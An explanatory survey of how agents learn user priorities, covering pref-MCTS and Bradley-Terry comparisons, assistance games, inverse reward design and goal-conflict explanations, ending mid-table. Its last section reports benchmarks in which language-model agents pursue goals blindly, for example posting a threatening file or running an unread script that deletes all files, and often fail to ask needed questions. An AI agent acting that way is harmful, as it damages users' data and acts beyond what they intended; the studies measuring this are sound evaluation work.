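An agent can also learn a user's priorities from pairwise comparisons, in which the user sees two schedules and picks the better one. The household user might see "dinner, table, post" next to "table, watering, vacuuming, post" and pick the first, without having to decide what a dinner is worth.

People tend to agree more when they compare pairs than when they give scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' rankings of aesthetic quality had correlations with the group's consensus of 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs and 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores. The annotators also used the scoring scale differently. One gave the extreme scores of 1 or 5 10 per cent of the time, and another did so 81 per cent of the time. An agent with a single user avoids most of this problem, but that user would still have to apply the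 scale in the same way every evening.

### How pref-MCTS works

In 2023, Dann and colleagues introduced pref-MCTS, a scheduler that keeps the tree search of the goal-counting schedulers but replaces the goal count with a function learned from comparisons.

1. A goal-counting scheduler produces a first batch of trajectories.
2. The program draws pairs of trajectories at random and shows the user their performance vectors. The user picks the better one or calls them equal. If the user calls them incomparable, the program ignores the pair.
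3. A neural network learns a function r that gives each performance vector a score, with higher scores for the vectors the user tends to prefer.
4. The program rescales r.
5. The tree search produces a new batch of trajectories, using r in place of the goal count.
6. The program returns to step 2 with all the trajectories so far, and stops when the user is satisfied or has answered a set number of questions.

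Step 3 relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of a user preferring trajectory k to trajectory l is

P(k over l) = e^r(k) / (e^r(k) + e^r(l)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(k) − r(l))).

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, it is 0.5. The probability of choosing the higher-scoring schedule is 0.73 for a gap of 1 and 0.88 for a gap of 2. Suppose r is 2.1 for dinner, table and post, 1.1 for dinner and vacuuming, and 0.1 for the four small chores. Under the model, the user will choose the first schedule over the second 73 per cent of the time, and over the third 88 per cent of the time. Chess ratings use the same model, with players in place of schedules.

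Training fits r by minimising a penalty. For each answer, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that answer. If the user picks dinner, table and post over the four small chores, the penalty is −ln 0.88 = 0.13. The opposite answer would give a penalty of 2.13, and training would push the two scores closer together. An answer of "equal" counts as half a choice for each option. The network scores both vectors with the same parameters, so showing them in the opposite order can't change the prediction.

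Step 4 rescales r because the search adds a bonus to each step's average score to favour steps it has rarely tried. If r ranged only from 0 to 0.01, the bonus would outweigh the average score, and the search would keep switching between steps with little regard for how well they had done. With a range of 0 to 1,000, the bonus would have little effect, and the search would keep choosing whatever did well first. The program therefore shifts and scales r to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on a fixed set of trajectories from the default scheduler, which leaves the ranking of the trajectories unchanged.

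### Tests with simulated users

Dann and colleagues first tested pref-MCTS on the simulated users and ten-goal tasks described earlier. They compared it with the same two schedulers, the one that counts goals and the one that has access to the user's scoring function. The program generated new goal-plan trees for every task, so the goals kept their meaning but the steps towards them changed. The results are averages over 50 trials.

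When the simulated user gave each goal a different weight, pref-MCTS improved greatly after a few dozen comparisons and matched the scheduler that knew the weights after about 80. When the weights also changed with the three-valued condition, pref-MCTS needed about 250 comparisons to reach its best performance, which closed most but not all of the gap.

That is roughly 80 comparisons per condition. If the pattern continued, ten kinds of day with unrelated weights would require about 800. Dann and colleagues expect real users' priorities to be easier to learn, because some goals probably matter in any weather, and what the agent learns about those on dry days also applies in the rain.

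For a simulated user who cared about how long each goal took, retraining the network after every 5 or 25 answers worked much better than after every 100. Dann and colleagues think this is because the goal-counting scheduler rarely serves such a user well, so with large batches the network learns mostly from poor trajectories and evaluates good ones poorly.

The household robot would have an extreme version of this problem. Given an hour, a perfect goal-counting scheduler always does the same four small chores, so every pair in the first batch would show the user the same set of finished tasks. The robot couldn't learn from the user's answers how much dinner matters to them. Starting with more varied schedules, including some that achieve fewer goals, would fix this.

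The experimenters also made the simulated user inconsistent by adding random noise to both scores before each comparison. (The paper's printed formula for these answers swaps its two cases, but the text makes clear that the label goes to the preferred trajectory.) Performance barely changed until noise reversed about 10 to 15 per cent of the answers. With 25 per cent reversed (50 per cent would make the answers completely random), performance was clearly worse but still better than with counting goals.

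### Ten people and a Mario game

Dann and colleagues then recruited ten colleagues and students with computer science backgrounds. An automated player controlled Mario in a simplified version of the game *Super Mario World*, with four goals: complete the level, find a secret area, find the character Yoshi and find a mushroom. The participants compared performance vectors, which also showed the completion time, the coins earned and the enemies defeated.

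Each participant made ten comparisons, the scheduler produced a new batch, and the participant made ten more. Together, the 20 comparisons took less than five minutes. The participants then compared average results for the original goal-counting batch with those for the learned batches. All ten participants preferred the learned schedules, seven of them strongly. The second round of comparisons brought no noticeable improvement over the first.

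If fewer than 74 per cent of such people preferred the learned schedules, the chance of getting ten out of ten would be under 5 per cent. So the study is reasonable evidence that most people like these participants would prefer them to schedules that maximise the number of goals. But a goal-counting scheduler is easy to beat when users care much more about one goal than the rest, and completing the level was a high priority for many of the participants. Their preferences were also often simple, so asking each person to rank the goals and name anything else that mattered might have worked as well, but the study didn't test this.

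Participants took 15 seconds or less per comparison. At that pace, the 80 comparisons for a simulated user with fixed weights would take up to 20 minutes, and the 250 for three conditions would take up to about an hour. A household user might accept that if the robot spread the questions over several weeks.

### When people change their answers

Real people may be too inconsistent for pref-MCTS to work well. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants asked their own questions and chose between two chatbot answers, one of which used stored information about them. Ten participants repeated some of the choices three days later without seeing their earlier ones.

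| Original preference | Same answer preferred again | Error rate this would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 (59%) | 29% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 (74%) | 15% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 20% |

The last column assumes that every judgement has the same independent chance e of being wrong, so two judgements agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². An error rate of 20 per cent is above the level at which pref-MCTS's performance began to get worse. The true rate may be lower, because some people may have changed their minds or called the chatbot answers about equal the second time. Choosing between chatbot answers is also probably harder than choosing between an evening with dinner and one without.

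The errors were more common when the preference was slight. The noise in Dann and colleagues' simulation has the same effect, because a small disturbance can reverse only a close comparison. A household user who can't decide between having the floor vacuumed and having the table laid and the post sorted may well give a different answer next week, but the wrong choice loses only 1 in value.

A more basic problem is that some answers may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, and gave different answers when asked again months later. People also construct preferences on the spot, and can choose A over B but then score B higher. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from existing feedback data, the majority verdict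 on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

If someone chooses A over B 75 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model treats this as a mild preference for A, which Ghafouri and colleagues accept is often reasonable. But a person with no preference who tends to pick the option on the left could produce the same figure if A is usually on the left, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. Randomising the order, rewording questions and repeating some of them can help identify such answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect choices between clearly better and worse options to be fairly stable. They are mainly concerned about abstract or value-laden judgements, which household chores seldom require.

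### How much better?

A comparison doesn't record how strongly the user prefers the better option. Dann and colleagues give the example of a user who would score three trajectories at 0.1, 0.2 and 10. The user prefers the second to the first and the third to the second. Both preferences look the same in the data, although the second difference in score is 98 times as large as the first.

The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a gap from how often people contradict themselves. If the user never does, a larger gap always fits the answers better, so the gap the network learns depends on details such as how long it trains.

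This matters only when outcomes depend on chance, because the agent then has to average their scores. If it knows what each schedule will lead to, it needs only the ranking. Suppose the network has learned scores of 1, 2 and 3 for the three trajectories, and the agent can either get the middle outcome for certain or take a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 60 per cent chance of the worst.

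| | Middle outcome for certain | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score | **2** | 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 |
| User's own score | 0.2 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.1 = **4.06** |

The agent takes the safe option, though the gamble is worth about 20 times as much to the user. In the simulated tests, the learned scores rose roughly in line with the true ones, but Dann and colleagues point out that none of their simulated users had such a large jump.

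Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a related result for language models in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. People who train these models usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and another improves the style of its answers to two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three. The comparisons would be the same if the medical correction were worth only 0.1, which would make the second model better, so no training method that uses only such data can always choose the best available model.

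The household robot partly avoids this problem, because its user compares whole schedules. Someone who chooses dinner over the four small chores has weighed them against each other directly. The problem returns if the user only compares schedules for the same kind of day. The robot could then learn the best schedule for dry days and the best one for rainy days, but a designer couldn't use those comparisons to choose between a robot that does better on dry days and one that does better on rainy days.

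Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking people how much they would pay to get the better answer. They collected over 25,000 such judgements from five people, who reported that naming an amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. This test favours the model trained on amounts, since it was tested on the same kind of answer, but it shows that the amounts weren't just noise.

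The amounts were hypothetical. Asking for numbers also causes the same problem that Lieder and colleagues' assistant had when users put percentages on their goals. One compromise is to ask whether the user prefers an option slightly or strongly. Dann and colleagues asked this about whole batches at the end of their study, but not in the comparisons that trained the scheduler.

### Features nobody recorded

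Dann and colleagues write that pref-MCTS can learn any preference function, provided the performance vector captures everything relevant. If the vector records only whether the dishes are done, the robot cannot learn from any number of comparisons that the user needs them by 9:30. Similarly, it cannot learn that the user wants the garden watered only on dry days if the vector omits the weather.

A missing feature can also lead the agent to learn something false. Suppose the robot often breaks a plate when it hurries, and the vector records finishing times but not broken plates. The user keeps rejecting the hurried evenings, so the network gives low scores to early finishes. The robot then slows down at everything, including vacuuming, even though no plates are at risk there. The Mario study couldn't reveal this mistake, because the participants saw only the performance vectors and could not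 react to anything the vectors left out.

A designer can reduce the risk by recording raw events and letting the agent learn which patterns matter. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, do this for preferences about the order of events. In their example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most wants it to start with tulips and then pollinate at least one other type. The agent uses the supervisor's comparisons between flower sequences to build a small state machine that sorts sequences into ranked classes, without being told which pattern matters.

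Rahmani and Fu prove that their algorithm finds the smallest correct machine if the comparisons are informative enough. In general, however, deciding whether any machine of a given size fits a set of answers is NP-complete, so it can take a lot of computation. Somebody also has to choose which events to record, and the agent can't learn about broken plates if they aren't recorded.

### Learning between batches

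Dann and colleagues describe pref-MCTS as learning during execution, but it updates its learned function only between batches of trajectories, after the user has compared some of the results. If the household user orders a takeaway while the robot is cooking, the robot carries on cooking. Even after the next round of questions, the takeaway can affect the schedule only if the performance vector records it.

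The training penalty also gives every answer the same weight, however old it is. Suppose the user has preferred vacuuming the floor to watering the garden 20 times, then buys some expensive plants and starts to prefer watering. If nothing else distinguishes the schedules, the Bradley-Terry model will not favour watering until the user has chosen it more than 20 times.

One remedy is to give older answers less weight. If each new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10 per cent, six answers are enough to reverse the ranking. The disadvantage is that the total weight can never exceed that of ten new answers, so a few careless replies have more influence. Statisticians have developed versions of the Bradley-Terry model in which scores change over time. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) describes estimating the scores at a given moment by weighting comparisons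 by time, and notes that the model is important to the Glicko system for rating players.

Fading suits gradual changes better than sudden ones. In *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022) instead assume that scores stay constant between abrupt changes, and estimate when those changes happened. An agent could use this method to discard answers from before the new plants arrived. It would still need several answers to distinguish a change of mind from a slip, particularly if people contradict themselves as often as they did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

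### Is a learned function just another proxy?

A learned preference function r is still a proxy for what the user wants. Because the search selects trajectories with high values of r, it will tend to find ones that r scores too highly, as happens with over-optimised reward models.

But pref-MCTS can correct some of these mistakes. If r overrates sorted post, the search will exploit that error, and the next batch will contain too much post-sorting. The user can then reject those schedules, which provides evidence for correcting r. A goal count isn't corrected this way, and neither is a function that the agent learns once and then optimises for years. Small batches worked better for the simulated user who cared about timing, which suggests that frequent correction matters in practice.

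This protection ends when the user stops answering, and it doesn't cover features missing from the vector. Dann and colleagues also train on every answer and keep the version of r with the lowest training error, because they don't want to burden the user with extra questions. They therefore have no separate check on how well r predicts new choices. The program could make this check without extra questions by predicting each new batch of answers before training on it.

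A learned function can be worth using even if it's imperfect. For the household robot's hour, it only has to rank the schedule with dinner, table and post above the other three schedules that waste no time. If it ranks dinner and vacuuming first, the user loses 1, compared with 8 under the goal count.

### Preferred plans and helpful plans

Even a function that predicted every choice correctly would fail the user if those choices were bad guides to what helps. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people choose the plans that help them, using 126 participants and 300 questions, which were either maths problems or trivia that required several searches. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each question. Participants picked the plan they thought would help them more, then followed one of the two, assigned at random, with a calculator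 or search tool and a three-minute limit.

The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan. The researchers called a plan more helpful if people using it answered more accurately and quickly, after a statistical adjustment for differences in skill. The table shows how often each method of choosing between two plans picked the more helpful one, which guessing would do 50 per cent of the time.

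| Way of choosing | Maths (%) | Trivia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that most users preferred | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Plan that GPT-4o judged more helpful | 58.7 | 56.3 |
| Plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3 | 62.7 |
| Six reward models (lowest to highest) | 51.3–60.0 | 50.7–53.3 |

Users' preferences were hardly better than guessing at identifying the more helpful plan. This may be partly because the study had only about seven attempts per plan, which makes it uncertain which plan in a pair really helped more. That uncertainty would pull every figure in the table towards 50 per cent. But participants were also generally about as accurate and fast with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen, and this result doesn't depend on labelling one plan in each pair as more helpful. It suggests that the problem isn't simply that different people need different plans.

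Users seem to have judged the plans partly by their appearance. In both subjects, they tended to prefer plans with fewer steps. Simple features such as length and wording shared with the question explained 12 to 14 per cent of the variation in users' preferences, but at most 5 per cent of the variation in helpfulness.

Balepur and colleagues also read through all 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. One question asked how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game, given her total points over 15 games. Most users chose a plan that used season totals and divided by the number of games at the end. Only 30 per cent of those who followed it got the answer right first time, while everyone who followed the other plan, which used points per game from the start, got it right. Another popular plan used a single search to answer a trivia question. It looked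 efficient, but the search tool returned the wrong page.

These participants were predicting how well a plan would work before using it. In pref-MCTS, the user instead compares what the schedules achieved. The household user doesn't have to guess whether a recipe will succeed, because the vector shows whether dinner was ready. Balepur and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against asking users to choose between methods than against asking them to choose between outcomes.

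Outcomes can still be hard to judge from a written description. Someone who reads "dinner ready at 7:00, floor not vacuumed" may not realise how much the crumbs will bother them when the guests arrive. Where success is measurable, as with the maths questions, an agent can learn from what actually helped. Balepur and colleagues recommend doing this more often, but add that preferences still matter, because optimising only for helpfulness would be paternalistic. The household example has no correct answer, because whether the evening went well depends largely on what the user thinks of it.

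### Several objectives at once

The function in pref-MCTS gives each schedule a single score, so it can always rank any two. Users sometimes can't say which of two schedules they prefer, and pref-MCTS discards those answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that "incomparable" is a useful answer because it shows where the user's objectives conflict, such as when one car journey is faster and another is safer.

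Their model gives each trajectory a separate score on every objective. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first trajectory's advantages over the second, and let s be the standard deviation of those two numbers. Each possible answer gets a strength:

- The first is better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- The second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- They are equal: α
- They are incomparable: γ√2 s + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to that answer's strength. The constants α, β and γ describe how readily this user calls options equal or incomparable. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, the user chooses a trajectory that is better by 3 on both objectives with probability 0.84. If it is better by 3 on one objective and worse by 3 on the other, the user calls the pair incomparable with probability 0.94. With a single objective and no option to answer "equal" or "incomparable", the model reduces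 to Bradley-Terry.

Drago and colleagues also work out what the agent could learn from unlimited answers if people behaved as the model assumes. It could always learn the total score across objectives. With two objectives, it could also recover the separate scores, except for which objective is which and how large the differences between them are. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives would produce the same answers. The agent can therefore find the schedule with the best total score, but it may not know how much of each objective the user would be giving up. The designer also has to tell it how many objectives there are.

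Another approach is to tell the user how to weigh the objectives before asking for a choice. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each comparison comes with a set of weights, and the answer indicates which option is better under those weights. This can teach an agent to serve many priorities. But a person who can't say whether dinner is worth two vacuumed floors or five may also find it hard to judge schedules as if dinner were worth three.

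Sometimes the objectives belong to different people. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward function from each person's comparisons. In one simulated task, one teacher wanted a running robot to go fast and the other wanted it to save energy. An agent that learned a single reward from both teachers' answers made no progress for either. LEMUR produced a set of policies with different compromises, including some that served each teacher nearly as well as policies trained on the true rewards.

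The standard version used 3,900 comparisons per teacher, although 260 were enough for adequate results. Pref-MCTS needed only 80 for a user with fixed weights, but it chooses between plans that a programmer has supplied, while LEMUR also has to learn how to move. In the only test with human teachers, the researchers themselves played both roles and answered 200 questions each. Adikari and colleagues let the people concerned choose from the finished set, so a couple who disagree about the vacuuming would still have to settle on one policy.

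Users can also give more information per answer than a comparison allows. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets them adjust targets and limits after seeing some options. A doctor planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer might aim to cover more than 95 per cent of the tumour, refuse any plan that covers less than 90 per cent, and set similar limits on the dose to the bladder. If every plan with 95 per cent coverage comes too close to the bladder limit, the doctor can lower the coverage target. The system then shows new plans and looks outside the stated limits for good options the doctor might have missed.

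Chen and colleagues tested the method on treatment plans for three real patients and in a study where people chose images for magazine covers. They report that it made decisions more efficient and users more confident. The method requires users who can think in terms of measurable limits, as doctors planning radiotherapy do. The system interprets a moved limit as a ranking of the plans on display, with those closest to the new limit first, so a doctor who lowers a limit just to see what happens will change what the system learns about their priorities.

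## Deciding when to ask, show options or act

An agent that is unsure of its user's priorities can act on its best guess, ask a question, or show the user some options before acting. Questions and options take up the user's time, so the agent needs a way to judge when they are worth it.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the household robot has its usual hour on a dry day, but the guests may cancel. If they do, the user will eat out, and neither a cooked dinner nor a laid table will be worth anything. The robot has narrowed its choice to two plans.

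| Plan | Value if the guests come | Value if they cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner, table, post | 13 | 1 |
| Table, watering, vacuuming, post | 5 | 5 |

If the guests are as likely to come as not, the dinner plan is worth (13 + 1) / 2 = 7 on average and the four small chores are worth 5, so a robot that acts now should cook. A robot that asks first can cook if the guests are coming and do the small chores if they aren't, which gives an average of (13 + 5) / 2 = 9. It is therefore worth asking as long as the question costs the user less than 2. In general,

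value of a question = average result of choosing after the answer − best average result of choosing now.

If p is the chance that the guests come, choosing after the answer has an expected value of 13p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 8p. Choosing now has an expected value equal to the larger of 1 + 12p and 5.

| Chance that the guests come | Choosing now | Asking first | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
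| 5% | 5 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 3 | 5 | 7.67 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 95% | 12.4 | 12.6 | 0.2 |

If the guests are 95 per cent likely to come, the robot would cook even without asking. Asking helps only on the one evening in twenty when they cancel, and it then gains 4. Asking is most useful when the chance that they will come is one in three, because the two plans are then equally good. The robot is more uncertain about the guests at even odds, but the answer helps it less.

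*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this difference between learning a lot and deciding better to Ronald Howard's 1966 paper on information value. In its example, an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller likes would reveal a preference but wouldn't help with the choice, whereas asking about a deadline might settle it.

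If an interruption reduces the value to the household user by 0.5, the robot should ask only when the chance of guests is between about 6 and 88 per cent. Asking is also less valuable when the answer is unreliable. If the user is wrong about the guests one time in ten, the value of asking when the chance of guests is 50 per cent falls from 2 to 1.4.

The robot can work while it waits for the user's answer, because both plans include laying the table and sorting the post. Those two chores take 20 minutes together, which still leaves the 40 minutes it needs for dinner.

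The same calculation applies to showing options. Pref-MCTS shows the user randomly chosen pairs of schedules, but an agent that accounted for the user's time would choose pairs for which the user's answer could change its plan.

### When only the user knows the reward

To work out what a question is worth, the robot needs a list of priorities the user might have and a probability for each. An assistance game is a model that builds uncertainty about the user's priorities into the robot's objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a game between a human and a robot, in which a parameter θ represents what the human wants. Both players know the initial probability of each value of θ, but only the human knows the actual value. At each step, both players act, see each other's action and receive the same reward, which depends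 on θ.

The robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee. The robot should help them get coffee rather than start wanting it for itself.

The human and the robot share a reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, even though the designer doesn't directly reward teaching or learning. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office items, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

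Suppose θ, the value of a paperclip, is 0.52. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one item of each kind, worth 1. A robot that assumes people always act as if they were alone would infer only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, when fifty of each item would have been worth 50. The person does better to make one of each, even though that is worth 0.04 less, if the robot takes this to mean that the two items are about equally valuable.

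Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that efficient demonstrations are not always the best way to teach. They also prove that there is a best joint strategy that depends only on the current situation and the robot's probabilities for θ, so the robot doesn't have to remember the whole history. This makes the problem much easier than most games in which players have private information, though solving it can still take a lot of computation.

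### An instruction as evidence

Suppose the user tells the robot to finish as many chores as possible. A robot that treats this instruction as its objective does the four small chores, but one that treats it as evidence of what the user wants has to consider which preferences would lead someone to give it. Assume that, before the instruction, the user was equally likely to have the priorities in the household example or to value every finished chore at 3.

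| Plan | Dinner matters most | All chores matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner, table, post | 13 | 9 |
| Table, watering, vacuuming, post | 5 | 12 |

In an assistance game, the instruction is one of the human's actions, so the robot treats it as evidence of what they value. Suppose 90 per cent of users who value all chores equally would give the instruction, along with 30 per cent of those who care most about dinner, perhaps because they haven't thought about short evenings. By Bayes' rule, the chance that dinner matters most falls from 0.5 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25. The dinner plan is then worth 10 on average and the small chores 10.25. If the robot first asks whether dinner matters most, the average is 12.25, before subtracting any value lost by asking. The robot therefore slightly favours the small chores, as the instruction literally requires, but asks first if asking loses less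 than 2.

This calculation gives a point of value the same weight in both columns. A utility function has no natural unit, so the designer has to justify that choice.

Inverse reward design infers what a designer wants from the objective they stated and the conditions they wrote it for. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) points out that designers usually picture certain situations and choose a reward that works in those, so the agent treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. The method assumes that a designer is likely to choose a proxy reward if it leads to behaviour with high true utility in the training environment (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018). The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work out which true rewards would have made that choice likely.

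If the user wrote the instruction for evenings with 95 minutes, the robot could finish all five chores every time. The instruction would have worked perfectly for either kind of user, so it doesn't help the robot tell them apart, and both kinds remain equally likely. With only an hour, the dinner plan is worth 11 on average and the small chores 8.5. The dinner plan also has the better worst case, 9 compared with 5. A cautious robot therefore cooks, despite the instruction, unless asking the user would reduce the plan's value by less than 1.5.

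The same instruction would mean something different if the user had watched the robot skip dinner on several one-hour evenings. A user who cared most about dinner would probably have changed the instruction by then. The assistance-game robot could use this kind of reasoning too, to estimate how likely each user is to give the instruction they gave.

The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* describes an agent that comes across lava after training in an environment that had none. Rewards for avoiding lava, ignoring it and seeking it out would all have produced the same behaviour in training, so the agent considers them equally likely. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues have the agent plan to avoid risk in such cases.

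OpenAI takes a similar view of instructions in its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told models to respect the user's underlying intent as well as the literal wording of instructions, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. A model that follows this guidance would treat the instruction about chores as strong evidence of what the user wants.

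### Priorities outside the list

The main objection to both models is that they fail if the user's true priorities aren't among the possibilities the agent considers. Suppose a baby is asleep next door, and the user would rather have a dirty floor than noise. Neither column in the table above allows for noise, so the robot has given this preference a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood of the evidence, so it stays at zero whatever the user does.

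The robot wouldn't ask about noise either, because it calculates that the answer couldn't change its plan. An agent that considers too few hypotheses can therefore be confident and wrong, and see no reason to check.

In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) add that earlier assistance games assume fixed preferences. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a cake, then decides it should be vanilla and serve 12, and mentions only when asked that it should be dairy-free. The designer couldn't have listed every such goal beforehand.

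One reply is to have the agent consider far more possible rewards. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that a few earlier studies used about ten or fewer, and scales assistance games up to an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. A list that long is much less likely to omit a particular combination of known features. But the designer still chooses the features, so a list of ways to value the five chores would leave out the sleeping baby however long it was.

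Ma and colleagues instead let the list grow. A language model reads the conversation, proposes goals the user might have, and removes those that no longer seem likely. It then compares the remaining sets of goals in pairs to estimate which are most probable. When language models scored the results, at least one version of the system matched or beat agents without explicit goal tracking in shopping, household and coding tasks, though it cost somewhat more.

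In a separate test with 30 multiple-choice questions, thinking of the right hypothesis was harder than comparing hypotheses. When the list of candidates included rewordings of the right answer, the pairwise method picked one of them every time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, the method was right only 33 per cent of the time, no better than a model that answered the question directly. Ma and colleagues also define the reward as the number of active goals satisfied, so even an agent that found every goal would need some other way to choose between them.

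An agent can also look for signs that its list of hypotheses is incomplete. If the user keeps doing things that every hypothesis makes unlikely, the agent has reason to doubt them all. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) mentions that a robot may lose "situational confidence" after seeing certain human actions and choose not to act. This is safer than confidently doing the wrong thing, but it leaves the user without help while the robot is inactive.

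### Showing which goals exclude which

Another approach is to leave the ranking to the user and explain what is possible. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, don't give the planner a utility function, because they assume the user's preferences are hard to elicit and may not fit one. The user selects goals that the plan must achieve, looks at the resulting plan, asks why it leaves out some other goal, and then changes the selection.

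To answer such questions, the software finds every minimal conflict, meaning a set of goals that no plan can achieve together even though some plan achieves any smaller part of the set. The household robot's hour has five:

- dinner, watering, vacuuming
- dinner, watering, table
- dinner, watering, post
- dinner, vacuuming, table
- dinner, vacuuming, post

Suppose the robot proposes dinner, table and post, and the user asks why it won't vacuum. The robot can answer using the last two conflicts. To have the floor vacuumed, the user must give up either dinner or both the table and the post. The user had no reason to make this comparison before seeing the options, and the robot can present it without knowing how much the user values any of the chores.

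*Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) extends the method to explain why goals conflict, by finding the smallest change that would remove the conflict. In the household example, ten more minutes would be enough for dinner, vacuuming and either the table or the post. The user might then ask the guests to come slightly later.

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, tested whether such explanations help people find better plans. They recruited crowd workers for three planning problems: delivering parcels, organising a parent's afternoon and running a Mars rover. Each problem had 100 participants, half of whom could ask questions. Every goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants earned £5 plus up to £2.50 depending on their points. The planner had no access to the point values.

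| Problem | Minimal conflicts | Effect of explanations on average score |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's afternoon | 25 | Higher throughout, statistically significant |
| Parcels | 37 | Higher, significant from about 15 minutes |
| Mars rover | 102 | Slightly higher, not significant |

Participants rated the explanations 6 out of 7 for helpfulness on average. But Eifler and colleagues excluded people who could ask questions but never did, and they couldn't apply that filter to the group without explanations. Eifler's thesis reports excluding 31 of 139 people from the group with explanations and 5 of 92 from the group without, including those who hadn't taken part properly. If people who ask no questions are also less motivated, excluding them from only one group would make the explanations look more useful than they were.

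The experimenters also gave participants their priorities, so the study is evidence that explanations help people handle conflicts between goals whose value they already know. The approach depends on explanations also helping people work out how much a goal matters to them, which the study does not show.

### Agents that don't ask

Many language-model agents carry on when they should stop or ask. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "blind goal-directedness" for a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. The paper presents 90 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. In 30 of them, a harmless instruction becomes harmful in context. For example, the agent is asked to post the contents of a file, which turns out to contain a threat. Another 30 tasks leave out important details, and the last 30 are contradictory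 or impossible.

In one of the ambiguous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without reading it, and that script deleted all the files.

Across nine models, the agents set out to do something undesirable in 80.8 per cent of tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3 per cent. In the ambiguous tasks, the figures were 74.0 and 42.6 per cent. Claude Opus 4 set out to do something undesirable least often, in 63.3 per cent of tasks overall, compared with 85.5 per cent for GPT-5. Some small models seemed safer only because they failed to finish what they started. Llama 3.2, for example, set out to do something undesirable in 88.8 per cent of tasks but completed it in 17.7 per cent.

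A language model judged the agents' behaviour and agreed with human judges 93.75 per cent of the time on a sample of 48 runs. Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks on trial runs until the tasks reliably brought out the problem, so the rates don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Telling agents to consider the context or to reflect before acting reduced the problem but left a substantial risk.

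In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models ask for what they need. Their 516 tasks use nine simulated apps for things like shopping, email and music. For example, a user might ask an agent to return a shirt and buy a larger one. If the agent finds that the user bought several shirts, that the larger size is out of stock, or that the price has gone up, it has to ask what to do.

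Chen and colleagues made these tasks by removing facts from existing ones, so they knew which questions an agent needed to ask. A language model played the user. It gave the missing facts when asked for them and answered any other question with something like "Please decide it yourself". To pass, an agent had to complete the task and ask every necessary question.

The best agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and passed 48.6 per cent of all the tasks and 35.7 per cent of those that combined two or three kinds of problem. The next table shows how much the missing answers affected an agent using GPT-5.5.

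| Condition | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| User refuses to answer | 12.8 |
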